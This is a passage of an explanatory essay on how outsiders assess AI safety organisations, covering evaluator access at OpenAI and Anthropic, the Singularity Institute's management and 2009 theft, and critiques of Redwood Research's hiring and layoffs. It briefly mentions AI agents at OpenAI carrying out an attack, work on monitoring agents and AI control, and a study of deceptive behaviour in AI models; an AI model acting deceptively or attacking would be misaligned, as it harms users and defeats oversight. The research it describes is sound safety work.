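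METR and Redwood had deeper access in another project at OpenAI that summer, but less freedom to publish. Each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents, and the two could see internal code and documents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions independently. Readers of the summary therefore don't have the investigators' word on whether something important is missing, as readers of the Hugging Face report do.

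Deep access doesn't require this much secrecy. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees broadly the same level of access as its own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions for matters such as customer data and some details of model design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. These terms look much better for outsiders, but they won't be properly tested until METR writes a report that Anthropic doesn't like.

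In November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo's terms, which he quotes, let OpenAI ask for confidential information to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

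Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which employees it meets. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The objection is strong because an assessor who sees only selected evidence can honestly reach a wrong conclusion. But Apollo has one useful protection, which is that it can report when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how that limits the findings.

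Who should pay for this kind of work is also unsettled. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it from the inside, while nonprofits in the pilots it is discussing would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A nonprofit that uses its own funds avoids this conflict, but its donors pay to check a very rich company.

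### Research that stays private

Nonprofits also keep some of their research private. In November 2018 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, announced that it would keep most of its new results inside the organisation unless it specifically decided to release them. His main worry was that MIRI's ideas might help others build powerful AI, a concern its staff had raised with Karnofsky in 2011. He also wanted researchers to think without asking whether each new idea was safe to share, and to spend their time on research instead of explaining it to outsiders. MIRI continued to publish some theoretical work.

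Without seeing the research, outsiders couldn't judge how well the first reason applied or whether the work was succeeding. At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that this line of research had largely failed. It deserves credit for saying so, but for two years its donors had lacked the evidence to reach that conclusion themselves.

Critics who assessed Redwood's work in 2023 believed that it had never written up a significant fraction of its research, and they didn't think it was holding the work back because of danger. Many of the results it did release appeared only on the Alignment Forum, a website that few machine-learning researchers outside AI safety read. Major conferences had accepted two of its papers.

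As the critics understood it, Redwood did much of this research to guide its own strategy and didn't want to spend time polishing it for others. Some of its leaders also worried that low-quality papers could do harm. The critics replied that a write-up takes perhaps 10–20% of the time spent on a project, and that a team needs one anyway to bring in new colleagues and get useful criticism. Their argument is persuasive for finished projects, but less so for quick experiments that a team drops after a week.

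Redwood could have been better value than it looked from outside if its unpublished work was good. The critics doubted this because some of their reviewers had seen part of that work and judged it generally weaker than the published work. Readers could not check that judgement. The two sides also disagreed about the published research, but anyone could read it and form an opinion. The critics were impressed by a paper on the inner workings of a language model, while Redwood considered its work on testing explanations of how models work more significant. Redwood's main funder, Open Philanthropy, had close ties to Redwood's staff and board and could ask about the unpublished work directly, so Redwood had less reason to write it up for anyone else.

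## How do outsiders judge an organisation's management?

In May 2012, the year after he interviewed the Singularity Institute's staff, Karnofsky published a long assessment of it on LessWrong and suggested that donors put their money aside for other organisations. Half of the assessment disputed the institute's ideas about AI. The other half, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* (2012), was about the institute itself and how well it was run.

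### Why he put so much weight on competence

GiveWell usually recommended charities that repeat something known to work, such as handing out bed nets against malaria. The institute wanted to work out how to build "Friendly AI", its name for a powerful AI whose goals match human values. Nobody had done this before, so Karnofsky had no record of similar projects to consult and relied heavily on his impression of the staff's general competence. He knew this could seem personal, so he used only public information and gave examples of what would change his mind.

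Karnofsky warned donors about survivorship bias. People who imagine what an ambitious charity might achieve tend to think of organisations they have heard of, which are mostly the effective ones. He said he would be "extremely wary" of a charity that seemed incompetent, even if he fully accepted its mission and saw nobody else pursuing it.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the Singularity Institute's executive director six months earlier, gave Holden Karnofsky a short reply immediately and a longer one in July, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He thought the institute would be easier to reform than to replace because it already had donors, supporters and experience with a difficult cause. He compared it with other groups working on AI risk, chiefly Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whereas Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks the public for money.

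One reader asked Karnofsky what an organisation would have to achieve to meet his standard, and how likely such an organisation was to appear within ten years if donors held back. This is a good question because a donor who thinks the problem is urgent can't fund an organisation that doesn't exist. Karnofsky's comparison makes more sense for donors who would just as happily support another cause.

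### The complaints and the replies

Karnofsky had read a large share of the institute's writing but hadn't found clear answers to three objections. He thought that even an AI designed to be "Friendly" would be extremely dangerous, that the institute ignored a possibly safer kind of "tool" AI that only gives advice, and that its predictions depended on too many specific assumptions all being true. Warning people about AI was one of the institute's main goals, and the lack of clear answers suggested to him that it was bad at this.

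Muehlhauser agreed that the arguments were often vague, but he quoted Yudkowsky's defence that almost every expert has a different "obvious" solution. Tool AI hadn't been the obvious one to pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, so the institute had no special reason to have dealt with it already. This is a fair answer on tool AI, but it doesn't excuse the vagueness, because a group that writes so much for the public should be able to state its own case clearly.

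The institute's supporters had pointed Karnofsky to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as impressive backers. He found no public statement from either man endorsing its specific views, and their talks at its annual conference gave him the impression that they disagreed with those views. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a better example. According to the notes of GiveWell's 2011 interview, Tallinn spent several days around San Francisco looking for someone who could rebut the institute's ideas, found nobody, and became a donor.

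Muehlhauser conceded that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said it hadn't tried very hard to get them. He pointed instead to the leading AI textbook, which had several pages on AI risk and discussed work by people associated with the institute. This suggested that some specialists took the subject seriously, but not that they thought the institute was well run.

One defender of the institute criticised the 2011 interview, saying that Karnofsky had chosen an employee who knew little about the institute's plans or finances, and that none of its leaders had seen the notes before publication. The notes contradict the second claim, because they include corrections from Amy Willey, the chief operating officer.

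Karnofsky repeated his complaint from that interview that the institute avoided outside tests of its work. It had since published a strategic plan and monthly updates, but he found they contained few measurable commitments beyond basic tasks such as designing a new website. Muehlhauser answered that developing commercial products would distract from the mission, and that research on events 30 years away can't get quick feedback. He also acknowledged that the Future of Humanity Institute did similar research and had many peer-reviewed publications and some major awards. This supports Karnofsky's complaint, although an Oxford group starts with more prestige than an independent charity.

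The sharpest disagreement was about rationality. Karnofsky thought the institute's staff and supporters often implied that they reasoned better than other people. The institute was setting up a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, to teach the skill. When he asked for evidence, people sent him to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of blog posts. He enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which can be accurate even if the author can't play. Successful companies, prestigious awards or clear innovations would have convinced him more. He feared that an unjustified belief in its own rationality would lead the institute to dismiss its critics and hire people who already agreed with it.

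Muehlhauser replied that rationality predicts success only weakly and that inheriting a billion dollars predicts it more reliably. Karnofsky thought rationality was a strong predictor among people as well educated and comfortable as the institute's supporters. Muehlhauser answered that the studies showing a weak link had been done on privileged Westerners. But he admitted that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their rationality, and that the institute's leaders had at times been "pretty irrational about organizational development".

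Karnofsky's remaining complaint about the work was that little of it seemed to concern Friendly AI. The staff published few papers for a team of their size and spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, while Yudkowsky was writing popular books. Muehlhauser said this was deliberate. He argued that the institute had to attract supporters first because a proper research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians. The staff had described much the same plan in 2011, so he hadn't invented it to answer Karnofsky.

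Karnofsky accepted that some of his criticisms were weaker if the mission was that broad, but he thought a broad mission also raised the standard for the organisation. Donors can see whether a charity delivers a specific piece of research it promised, but if it promises to reduce AI risk by whatever means seem best, they have little to go on except their opinion of the team.

### The theft

The $118,803 theft equalled 22% of the institute's $541,080 budget for the year. Karnofsky considered this a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both. He also complained that the institute had never publicly explained in enough detail what had happened.

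In his first reply, Muehlhauser dated the theft to 2010 and admitted that the institute had not monitored its funds closely enough to notice it in time. Karnofsky dated it to 2009, the year also given in the return that Reinhart had examined. One reader remembered a December 2009 email about it from Michael Vassar, then one of the institute's senior staff. Muehlhauser himself gave the year as 2009 in July, so 2010 was probably a slip.

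According to Muehlhauser's July reply, two former employees had taken the money. The institute had won stipulated judgments (court orders that both sides agree to) requiring them to repay all of it, but had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. It had moved its money into fewer bank accounts, which at least three staff members now checked regularly. The treasurer, who was neither an employee nor a board member, checked them too.

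These checks would probably expose a theft sooner, but they wouldn't necessarily prevent one. One reader suggested requiring two people to approve any large payment, which would make it harder for one person to steal. Another looked for an independent audit of the accounts and couldn't find one. His friend, an accounting student, said he would never donate to a charity without an independent audit. Audits can miss theft too, but with one, donors wouldn't have had to rely entirely on the institute's own description of its controls.

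Theft from charities isn't rare. KQED's *Local Nonprofits on List of Organizations Hit by Theft, Fraud* reports that the Washington Post found more than 1,000 US nonprofits that had disclosed a "significant diversion" of assets between 2008 and 2012, mostly through theft or embezzlement. At the Tides Foundation, a large grantmaker, a long-time employee used false invoices and reports to take about $45,000 a year for three years. Joe Stephens, one of the Post's reporters, said that being a victim doesn't make an organisation bad, but that donors should ask what happened and what it has done to prevent a repeat.

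The Singularity Institute had a reasonable answer to the second question by 2012, but it was slow to answer the first, and the loss was still very large for an organisation of its size.

### Before and after September 2011

Muehlhauser had already agreed with many of the organisational complaints before Karnofsky published them. His first reply was mostly a list of what had changed since September 2011, when he joined the staff. It also covered publications and outsourcing, but these were the main entries on management:

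| Area | Before September 2011 | May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | No strategic plan | A plan with input from all staff, approved by the board |
| Donor records | No working database | A comprehensive database |
| Supervision | Very little direct management | The director monitored all projects and met each employee regularly |
| Worklogs | None | Staff shared theirs with the director, who shared his with them and the board |
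| Project costs | Almost no detailed tracking | Detailed tracking of major projects where possible |
| Bookkeeping | The accountant's recommendations ignored | Working with the accountant and looking for a good bookkeeper |
| Bank accounts | Too little monitoring to catch the theft in time | Fewer accounts, with three or four people checking them |
| Public updates | Very little communication | Monthly progress reports and question-and-answer posts |

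Muehlhauser said the list showed the institute "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". The middle column is fairly believable because it is so embarrassing. Outsiders could read the monthly reports, but they had to take his word for the donor database and the worklogs.

Judging by the dates gives the new management slightly too much credit. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) announced the plan on 26 August, before Muehlhauser joined the staff. Muehlhauser also pointed out that some improvements were older, and gave much of the credit to Willey, who had arrived in December 2009. She had set up monthly board meetings by February 2010 and monthly financial reports by December 2010.

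A strategic plan also helps outsiders judge an organisation only if the organisation can fail to meet it. In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012), Muehlhauser reviewed each goal and noted that the plan had no timeline, though he remembered hoping to achieve most of the goals by the end of 2012. He said the institute had met the first goal, clarifying the open problems in its research, "to some degree", with more to come in August. *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012) told donors that the institute had already achieved most of the plan's near-term goals. Without deadlines or measurable targets, donors couldn't easily tell whether this was good progress, as Karnofsky had complained in May.

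### Why the problems lasted so long

Yudkowsky commented that the improvements couldn't have happened if donors had waited to see them before giving more money. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He thought worklogs, a donor database, staff dinners and having a few people watch the bank accounts cost very little. Better bookkeeping and a new website cost more, but less than some things the institute had already paid for, such as flats in Berkeley for visiting fellows.

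He added that most of the fixes were in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He had no management experience when he took over, so he read what experts recommended, consulted people who had solved the same problems, and did what they said. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had asked for their advice before. He blamed the long delay on "a gap in general rationality", which is close to what Karnofsky had said.

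Yudkowsky then clarified that money hadn't been the only problem. He had known he couldn't run the institute himself, and the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. Donations had kept it going until it found Muehlhauser, and had let it risk paying him before anyone knew he would become director. After a further conversation, Muehlhauser said he thought more highly of Yudkowsky's rationality, because several apparent mistakes now looked harder to foresee or not like mistakes at all.

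Insiders gave conflicting accounts of the institute. One estimated that staff had spent 400 to 1,800 hours on earlier attempts at a strategic plan, abandoning each when it took too long. This person also said the fellowship programme was partly meant to find new managers. Another insider doubted this, because the programme's internal scoring system gave fellows no points for improving the organisation and almost none for administrative work. When he offered to help run the institute, he was told he was too competent for the job and should start another business instead.

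Other readers thought the institute was fairly normal. One had watched several charities, including the Wikimedia Foundation, take years to grow from groups of enthusiasts into professionally run organisations. He said the necessary changes look obvious only afterwards. Another guessed that the institute was well below average among charities that survive, but about average or slightly better among all charities that people start.

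Muehlhauser is convincing about the cost of the fixes. Yudkowsky may still be right that the institute needed donations to survive until someone made those fixes, but steady funding also made them easier to put off. A business run this badly might have closed, but the institute had lasted about eleven years when Muehlhauser took over. Its age also weakens the excuse that young charities often struggle.

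### Do bad managers make bad researchers?

Karnofsky's case assumes that how the institute was run is evidence of whether its judgement about AI deserved trust. A LessWrong reader argued that charity management has real experts and good introductory books, which the institute had ignored for years, so it might also be ignoring the basics of AI when it disagreed with most AI researchers.

Good researchers and good managers need some of the same habits, such as asking people who know more and noticing when a plan isn't working. The institute had also claimed to be good at reasoning in general, which made the link between research and management harder to deny. Someone who claims to be unusually rational in general should be able to follow a beginners' handbook, whereas a mathematician who loses receipts hasn't contradicted anything she says about mathematics.

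On the other hand, failing to follow a bookkeeping handbook may reveal little about research ability, since nobody has written a handbook for making an unknown kind of AI safe. Universities employ administrators partly so that their researchers don't have to be good at both research and administration. Another reader argued that a person's record in the relevant field is easier to measure than their general rationality and better predicts the quality of their advice. On that view, donors should judge the research directly whenever they can. Yudkowsky had also recognised that he was a poor manager, and the institute let a recent intern take charge, which suggests better judgement than its accounts did.

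Later events don't fit the inference well. By 2016 Karnofsky thought that MIRI and the people around it had shown real insight by taking AI risk seriously early, when its management was poor. MIRI's management later improved, but in 2020 it reported that a major line of research had largely failed. These two examples suggest that donors shouldn't treat tidy accounts as strong evidence that the research is good, or untidy ones as decisive evidence against it. They don't prove that management and research judgement are unrelated, especially since good researchers often pursue ideas that fail.

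Poor administration is much better evidence about other things a donor cares about, such as whether staff will finish what they start and whether the money will be spent on the work. In 2009, a large share of the money was not spent on the work.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

The debate gradually shifted from management towards research. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion of how people might build general AI and why MIRI had chosen its approach. Later, Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers and outside reviewers commented on MIRI's papers, according to *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*.

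Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016) that he had become much more positive about work on AI risk. The full explanation, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, briefly praises MIRI's management. He wrote that MIRI had improved significantly since 2012, had dealt with some of his criticisms, particularly its lack of focus, and seemed better run than he would have predicted. He didn't revisit the bookkeeping or the theft, so this is useful as an informed outsider's impression but can't replace an audit.

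He changed his mind in small part because management had improved, but mainly because he realised he had misread the lack of endorsements. In 2012 he assumed that AI experts had strong arguments against the institute that they hadn't bothered to make. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and found that their colleagues mostly hadn't thought about the question, or avoided it for fear of looking unserious.

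The reaction to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on AI risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, surprised Karnofsky even more. He had found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, it received a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem. The criticisms he saw didn't persuade Karnofsky, and none used his argument about tool AI. He concluded that no established field had the expertise he had been looking for.

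In 2012 he also wanted the institute's staff to prove themselves through achievements elsewhere. By 2016 he thought that people with such achievements were often too busy to think carefully about AI risk, and that having thought about it for a long time mattered more. He still considered feedback loops very valuable, but no longer thought that a project would almost certainly fail without them.

Karnofsky also said that the 2012 assessment had left out some of the experiences behind his low opinion of the people around the institute. These people had seemed to him difficult to work with and worse than most at running organisations. Readers in 2012 could check the public evidence he gave, but they couldn't tell how much these other experiences had influenced his judgement.

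## How do outsiders judge whom an organisation hires and keeps?

In 2023 an anonymous group called Omega applied a narrower test than Karnofsky's to Redwood Research, where he was by then on the board. Omega looked at how much experience Redwood's staff had in machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's models, and why so many had left.

Omega's main authors included a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical person from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how people can do the most good. They showed Redwood a draft and published the critique on the Effective Altruism Forum at the end of March.

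### Who worked at Redwood

Redwood started in 2021, and over the next two years its research staff varied between 6 and 15. By March 2023 it had 10 researchers, some of them in trial periods. About 10 people had left, some by choice and others in several rounds of layoffs. Redwood recruited almost entirely from the effective altruism movement.

Few of Redwood's researchers had spent long in machine learning. According to Omega, the most experienced had worked at OpenAI for four years, which Omega considered about equal to a new PhD. Nate Thomas, the chief executive, had a PhD in physics and had published some machine-learning papers while earning it. Buck Shlegeris, the chief technology officer, had worked for three years as a software engineer and two as a researcher at MIRI, whose work was far from modern machine learning. Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI, and Jacob Steinhardt,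 a professor at Berkeley, had more experience and advised Redwood part-time.

### From inexperience to layoffs

Omega argued that the shortage of senior researchers was partly to blame for the layoffs. Without enough expert advice, Redwood put a lot of people on projects that a specialist would have expected to fail. When the projects failed, Redwood changed direction and let several people go. Omega thought this had happened at least twice.

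Its main example was Redwood's first project, which tried to make a language model that would never continue a story with someone getting hurt, even when people tried to trick it. In September 2022 the staff wrote that they had fallen well short. Omega found this unsurprising, because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect AI systems against similar tricks, with little success. Redwood had attempted a harder version of the problem. Omega thought that reviewing the literature more thoroughly and talking to some specialists could have saved a lot of time and money.

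Redwood had also taken up interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, and brought in Steinhardt to advise. Omega gave it credit for that. But Redwood expanded this work quickly too, temporarily taking on 30 to 50 junior people for a programme called REMIX. Omega heard that many of their projects had too little supervision and failed in predictable ways. It also pointed out that Redwood didn't intend to continue this research for more than another six months, so the programme would have been hard to justify even if it had gone well.

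REMIX looks worse still in Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt's account in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, published in January 2026. Greenblatt, now Redwood's chief scientist, recalled that he and his colleagues had become much more pessimistic about interpretability before the programme began teaching it to trainees. Shlegeris remembered wondering, in an empty classroom during a week's break, whether the research was worth so much of Redwood's effort.

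Training junior people may still have helped other organisations. Barnes said that Redwood's programmes and applicants had been the biggest single source of staff for the group that became METR, supplying three employees and two people working on a trial basis.

### How Redwood treated its staff

Omega based its criticism of the work culture on conversations with current and former staff, and with people who had spent time at Constellation, Redwood's shared workspace. It left out some details to protect these sources.

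The most serious allegation was that Redwood had fired several people after a setback, such as a personal problem or a conflict at work, had made them temporarily less productive. Omega knew of cases where people had little warning. Redwood had sometimes offered unpaid leave, but Omega believed it might not have done so consistently. Omega also described the rate of burnout as high and said some of Redwood's leaders didn't see burnout or rapid turnover as significant problems.

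Redwood also tried people out before hiring them. The longest trial Omega knew of lasted four months, and several people found the pressure and uncertainty stressful. Omega accepted that trials are one of the more reliable ways to tell whether someone suits a job, but it wanted Redwood to keep them short and explain what it expected.

Omega knew of at least four people who had left, considered leaving or turned down work because of the culture and the lack of diversity, mainly the shortage of women. It wrote that the leaders didn't see either issue as a priority, but Redwood privately disagreed. At Constellation, more than ten people had mentioned pressure to conform or defer to others. Between five and ten said that others there or elsewhere in the community saw them more as potential dates than colleagues.

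Some of this was probably not the managers' fault. Omega noted that many staff believed AI might soon cause a catastrophe, which could lead people to overwork under any manager. Redwood was changing who managed the research team and planned to give people feedback or two months' notice before letting them go. Omega welcomed this but was concerned that the leaders had allowed the earlier behaviour. It argued that even if powerful AI is close, the field needs people who can work on safety for years, so an employer that burns them out within a year harms other groups' research as well as its own.

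Readers' own experiences were mixed. One said they had joined Redwood expecting an awesome experience but had an awful one, mainly for the reasons Omega gave. A former contractor had learned from an automated email that Redwood was ending the contract early, and got no answer from several staff. After talking to Shlegeris, the contractor attributed this to poor communication. Barnes said that as a woman she felt very comfortable at Constellation, but that she was socially close to Redwood and sometimes oblivious to things that bother other people.

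Omega corrected parts of this section within days. It removed a complaint about flirting because the incident hadn't happened at Constellation. A reader objected that every workplace puts some pressure on people to behave in certain ways, so the complaint about deference meant little as written. Omega agreed that the complaint was hard to judge and added examples, such as people feeling unable to speak freely at lunch.

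The allegations about firings are harder to settle. *Against anonymous hit pieces*, a response to Omega's series, argued that people have a right to face their accusers and that anonymous accusations are easy to abuse. That worry is reasonable, but staff also have good reasons to hide their names. Omega could have made the claims easier to weigh without identifying anyone, for example by saying how many people Redwood had fired and how much notice they got.

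### What Redwood and other readers said

Thomas replied that he shared many of Omega's concerns but had important disagreements. He agreed that Redwood was producing too little research, and blamed much of this on its structure and weak management practices. He wanted a more stable team. Omega reported that he also thought the rapid expansion was a mistake. One reader was surprised that he hadn't addressed the shortage of senior researchers.

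Other readers argued about how Omega had measured experience. One said that modern machine learning is so new that many of its researchers never did a PhD in it. Omega answered that Google's AI labs expected a PhD, but accepted that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic didn't have one. It had described a new PhD's experience as "the minimum" at most major labs, and changed this to "typically the minimum".

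Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought a PhD was only a moderately good sign of skill. He said he would respect four years at a leading AI company notably more than a new PhD. But he thought Redwood should have given more weight to machine-learning experience when hiring, especially for its first project.

Steinhardt defended Shlegeris, whom he considered a stronger researcher than most people with PhDs in machine learning. He thought Shlegeris was weaker than they were at running experiments but very strong on concepts. Some of Omega's contributors thought more highly of Shlegeris as a result. Steinhardt's view deserves weight because he had worked with Redwood, though as an adviser he also had some reason to be generous.

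Another reader objected that senior researchers were scarce everywhere in AI safety, so Redwood could do little about the criticism. This reader also doubted that letting some experienced researchers go was a sign of bias, because employers learn a lot about people once they start work. Both points are fair, but as someone else replied, the shortage still matters to anyone deciding whether to work at Redwood or fund it.

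Steinhardt's other objection weakened Omega's argument more. He said that critics can make the failure of any ambitious project look obvious afterwards, and that people had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. Most machine-learning researchers would have called Redwood's problem infeasible, but he didn't consider that a reason to avoid it. He thought Redwood's mistake was taking too long to notice that its methods weren't working.

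Omega agreed that the choice of problem had been reasonable and rewrote the passage, but still thought that more background reading might have given the team a new idea. The revised argument is more plausible, but it makes a literature review much less important. A team can learn from other people's failures that a problem is hard, but may not learn when to give up on its own attempt.

One commenter told Omega, in *Omega's Shortform*, that they disagreed quite strongly with the critique's assessment of Redwood but wanted more people to scrutinise organisations in the field.

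### Redwood after the critique

Redwood had expanded on purpose. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, it set out in 2021 to double its technical staff every six months, a plan Shlegeris now calls "ambitious and foolish". At that rate, six people would have become nearly a hundred within two years. The actual numbers, which come from their account and from Omega's, were very different:

| When | Size |
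|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 6 or 7 staff |
| January 2022 | About twice as many technical staff |
| Mid-2022 | About 20 people, many of them interns |
| March 2023 | 10 researchers, some on trial |
| Late 2023 | 4 full-time staff |
| Low point, some time later | 2 researchers |
| Mid-2025 | 12 full-time staff |

Shlegeris said that some people left because they were temporary staff, and others because Redwood lost interest in the work they liked. Often both he and the person leaving partly wanted the departure. He would explain how they could try to make the job work, but warn them that he wasn't very optimistic. This sounds gentler than the process Omega described, but outsiders can't check a manager's account any more easily than an anonymous one.

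After Redwood finished its first paper on AI control in late 2023, its leaders seriously considered closing it and joining AI companies, where they thought they could put their ideas into practice more effectively. Staff asked about job security, and they had none. The possible closure probably explains much of the fall in Redwood's spending in 2024, and perhaps why it raised almost no money that year.

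Thomas and Shlegeris made most hiring decisions until around early 2023. Greenblatt, who was more sceptical of large teams, then gained more influence. Thomas ended up doing most of the non-research work as Redwood shrank.

Redwood did some of its most successful research while it was this small. Two or three people completed the control paper in about four months. Greenblatt then got most of the main results of a study of deceptive behaviour in AI models in about six weeks of focused work, although finishing the paper took much longer. An outsider in 2023 could easily have misjudged Redwood's research by taking the departures as a sign that the organisation was failing. Still, people lost their jobs because of the earlier mistakes.

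By 2026 Redwood had a strong reputation. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* highlights its joint investigation with METR of the attack by OpenAI's agents, and Coefficient has given Redwood a large new grant. This is good evidence that well-informed people respect Redwood, but some of them have respected it from the beginning. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, praised Redwood's engineering and management when it launched, while she was working at Open Philanthropy.

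Redwood doesn't seem to have taken Omega's advice to recruit more widely. Its careers page asks for a deep interest in AI safety and, for technical jobs, experience with machine learning and software engineering. It refers would-be fellows to MATS or a programme at Constellation, both of which mainly attract people who already want to work on AI safety. Redwood also still gives responsibility to people without senior titles. MATS's *Redwood Research* lists an "associate" member of technical staff as the leader of one of Redwood's research teams.

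### Does seniority predict good research?

Omega's argument assumes that senior researchers would have spotted the trouble early, but at least one didn't. *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles*, an early recruiting post, directed applicants to an essay in which Christiano explained why he was excited about Redwood's first project. Omega counted Christiano among the people with significant experience. His expertise was in alignment, and a specialist in defending models against tricks might have been more cautious, but that is a reason to find an adviser with the relevant expertise rather than a more senior one.

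Omega's own examples of good research also weaken its argument. It cited two papers that it considered at least as impressive as Redwood's best. Two independent researchers did most of the work on one, and two PhD students wrote the other. Nanda, who worked on the first, said that Steinhardt joined only after the core research was finished, to help write it up.

Greenblatt also fits the theory poorly. He joined in December 2021 with a bachelor's degree, according to Redwood Research's *Member of Technical Staff*, and went on to lead much of its best-known work. He had two years of practice at Redwood before the control paper, so his case doesn't prove that experience is unimportant, but someone who judged him by his CV in 2021 would have missed him. He came to Redwood through one of its training programmes, where he wrote teaching material and helped participants.

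The best evidence for Omega comes from Redwood's own leaders. They had talked seriously with two established researchers, Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, contrary to Omega's impression that they weren't trying to hire senior people. Perez and Shah chose Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead. Shlegeris thinks a larger staff would have worked "wildly better" with either of them. Greenblatt was less sure, because Perez knew less about running research then than he does now, and would have needed strong opinions about what Redwood should do.

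Greenblatt put many of the interpretability mistakes down to "just generically not being very good researchers". He meant that the researchers had poor judgement about what to try first and when to stop. People usually learn that judgement by working with a better researcher, and he didn't think reading advice would have been enough. He said the scientific literature had even misled the researchers by suggesting that people understood AI models better than they did, though he allowed that the researchers might have read it carelessly.

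Experience therefore seems to matter more for supervising other people than for having good ideas. A talented beginner can do excellent work alone or in a small group, but 30 trainees need somebody who can tell them by the second week that their project isn't working. Shlegeris also concludes that an organisation should know what it wants to do, and what it is good at, before it hires many people to do it. That advice would have been useful to Redwood in 2021 however experienced its recruits were.

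Redwood's history can't show how general this is. A better test would take AI safety groups that started at about the same time and record how experienced their researchers and supervisors were. Several years later, reviewers who didn't know which group had done which work could grade the results. There are few such groups, though, and donors may give more money to those with experienced staff, which would make it hard to separate the effects of experience and money.

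Comparing projects inside one organisation would avoid part of that problem. After the control paper, Redwood spent 16 or 17 months on a follow-up, about four times as long as on the original. Shlegeris blamed this partly on inexperienced staff and divided attention, and Greenblatt on people joining and leaving. But Shlegeris also said the first project had been unusually convenient to study and the second needed a much more complicated setup. A donor would need to see many more projects, including the ones Redwood abandoned, to know how much of the delay came from inexperience.

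## What should staff be paid, and which work should be outsourced?

A nonprofit that lacks experienced people, as Redwood did in its first years, can offer higher salaries or pay outsiders to do part of the work. The Singularity Institute was doing both in 2012, and its staff defended both practices in the comments under Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Muehlhauser used much the same argument for each. He thought only a few people could do the institute's most important work, so it made sense to spend money to give them more time for it. This is an argument from opportunity cost, the value of what a person could otherwise have done with the same hours.

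### Salaries at the Singularity Institute

Muehlhauser wrote that everyone except Yudkowsky earned between $42,000 and $48,000 a year. When he joined, most staff earned $36,000. His own salary as executive director was $48,000. He worked about 60 hours a week, so he calculated that he earned $15.38 an hour, only slightly more than the $14 starting rate for the institute's remote contract researchers. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000. One of the institute's ten largest donors said this was more than their own salary, but didn't mind.

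Muehlhauser argued that lower pay would be a false economy, and gave a trip to the eye doctor as an example. The bus took an hour and a half each way, and on a smaller salary he couldn't have afforded a taxi. He thought future civilisations would consider the lost time "profoundly stupid". If a return taxi cost $80 and saved him two hours, an hour of his work would have to be worth more than $40 for the institute to gain, which is over twice what it paid him. His example therefore assumes that his work was very valuable, which Karnofsky doubted.

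Some readers thought people who believed they were saving the world should accept lower pay and let the institute spend the difference on more staff or outside help. One estimated that a $48,000 salary left about $3,000 a month after tax. A one-bedroom flat in or near Berkeley cost about $1,500 and food about $600, leaving $900 for everything else, which seemed comfortable for a young person with no dependants. The estimate is reasonable, but going back to $36,000 would have taken away most of that $900, and Muehlhauser said most of the staff were already renting single rooms.

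He added that he would leave if the institute paid him much less. Another reader recalled that two staff members had once lived on about $20,000 each. Muehlhauser suspected they had been spending their savings or had found unusually cheap housing. If he was right, very low pay would have favoured people with their own money, who aren't necessarily the most committed or able.

Muehlhauser also had a personal interest in the answer. One reader complained that he had mostly repeated his conclusion, and that people should be especially wary of overconfidence when their own pay is at stake. The reader still thought $40,000 to $50,000 might well be the right level. Nonprofits usually handle this conflict of interest by having board members with nothing to gain set the director's pay, after looking at what similar organisations offer.

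Others suggested moving somewhere cheaper. Muehlhauser replied that San Francisco and New York were by far the best places to recruit people and meet influential supporters, and that New York was no cheaper. A reader who knew the Wikimedia Foundation said it had moved from Florida to San Francisco for similar reasons, but that some of its brightest recruits had then left for much better pay at companies such as Google and Facebook.

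Paul Crowley, a supporter in London, thought Muehlhauser was being too defensive and called the talk of taxis a rationalisation. Crowley admitted he couldn't bring himself to take the pay cut the institute's staff had taken. He argued that people will accept a somewhat lower salary for work that does good, but not a vastly lower one. Since the institute had to hire from the people who existed, he thought it should pay enough to attract and keep them.

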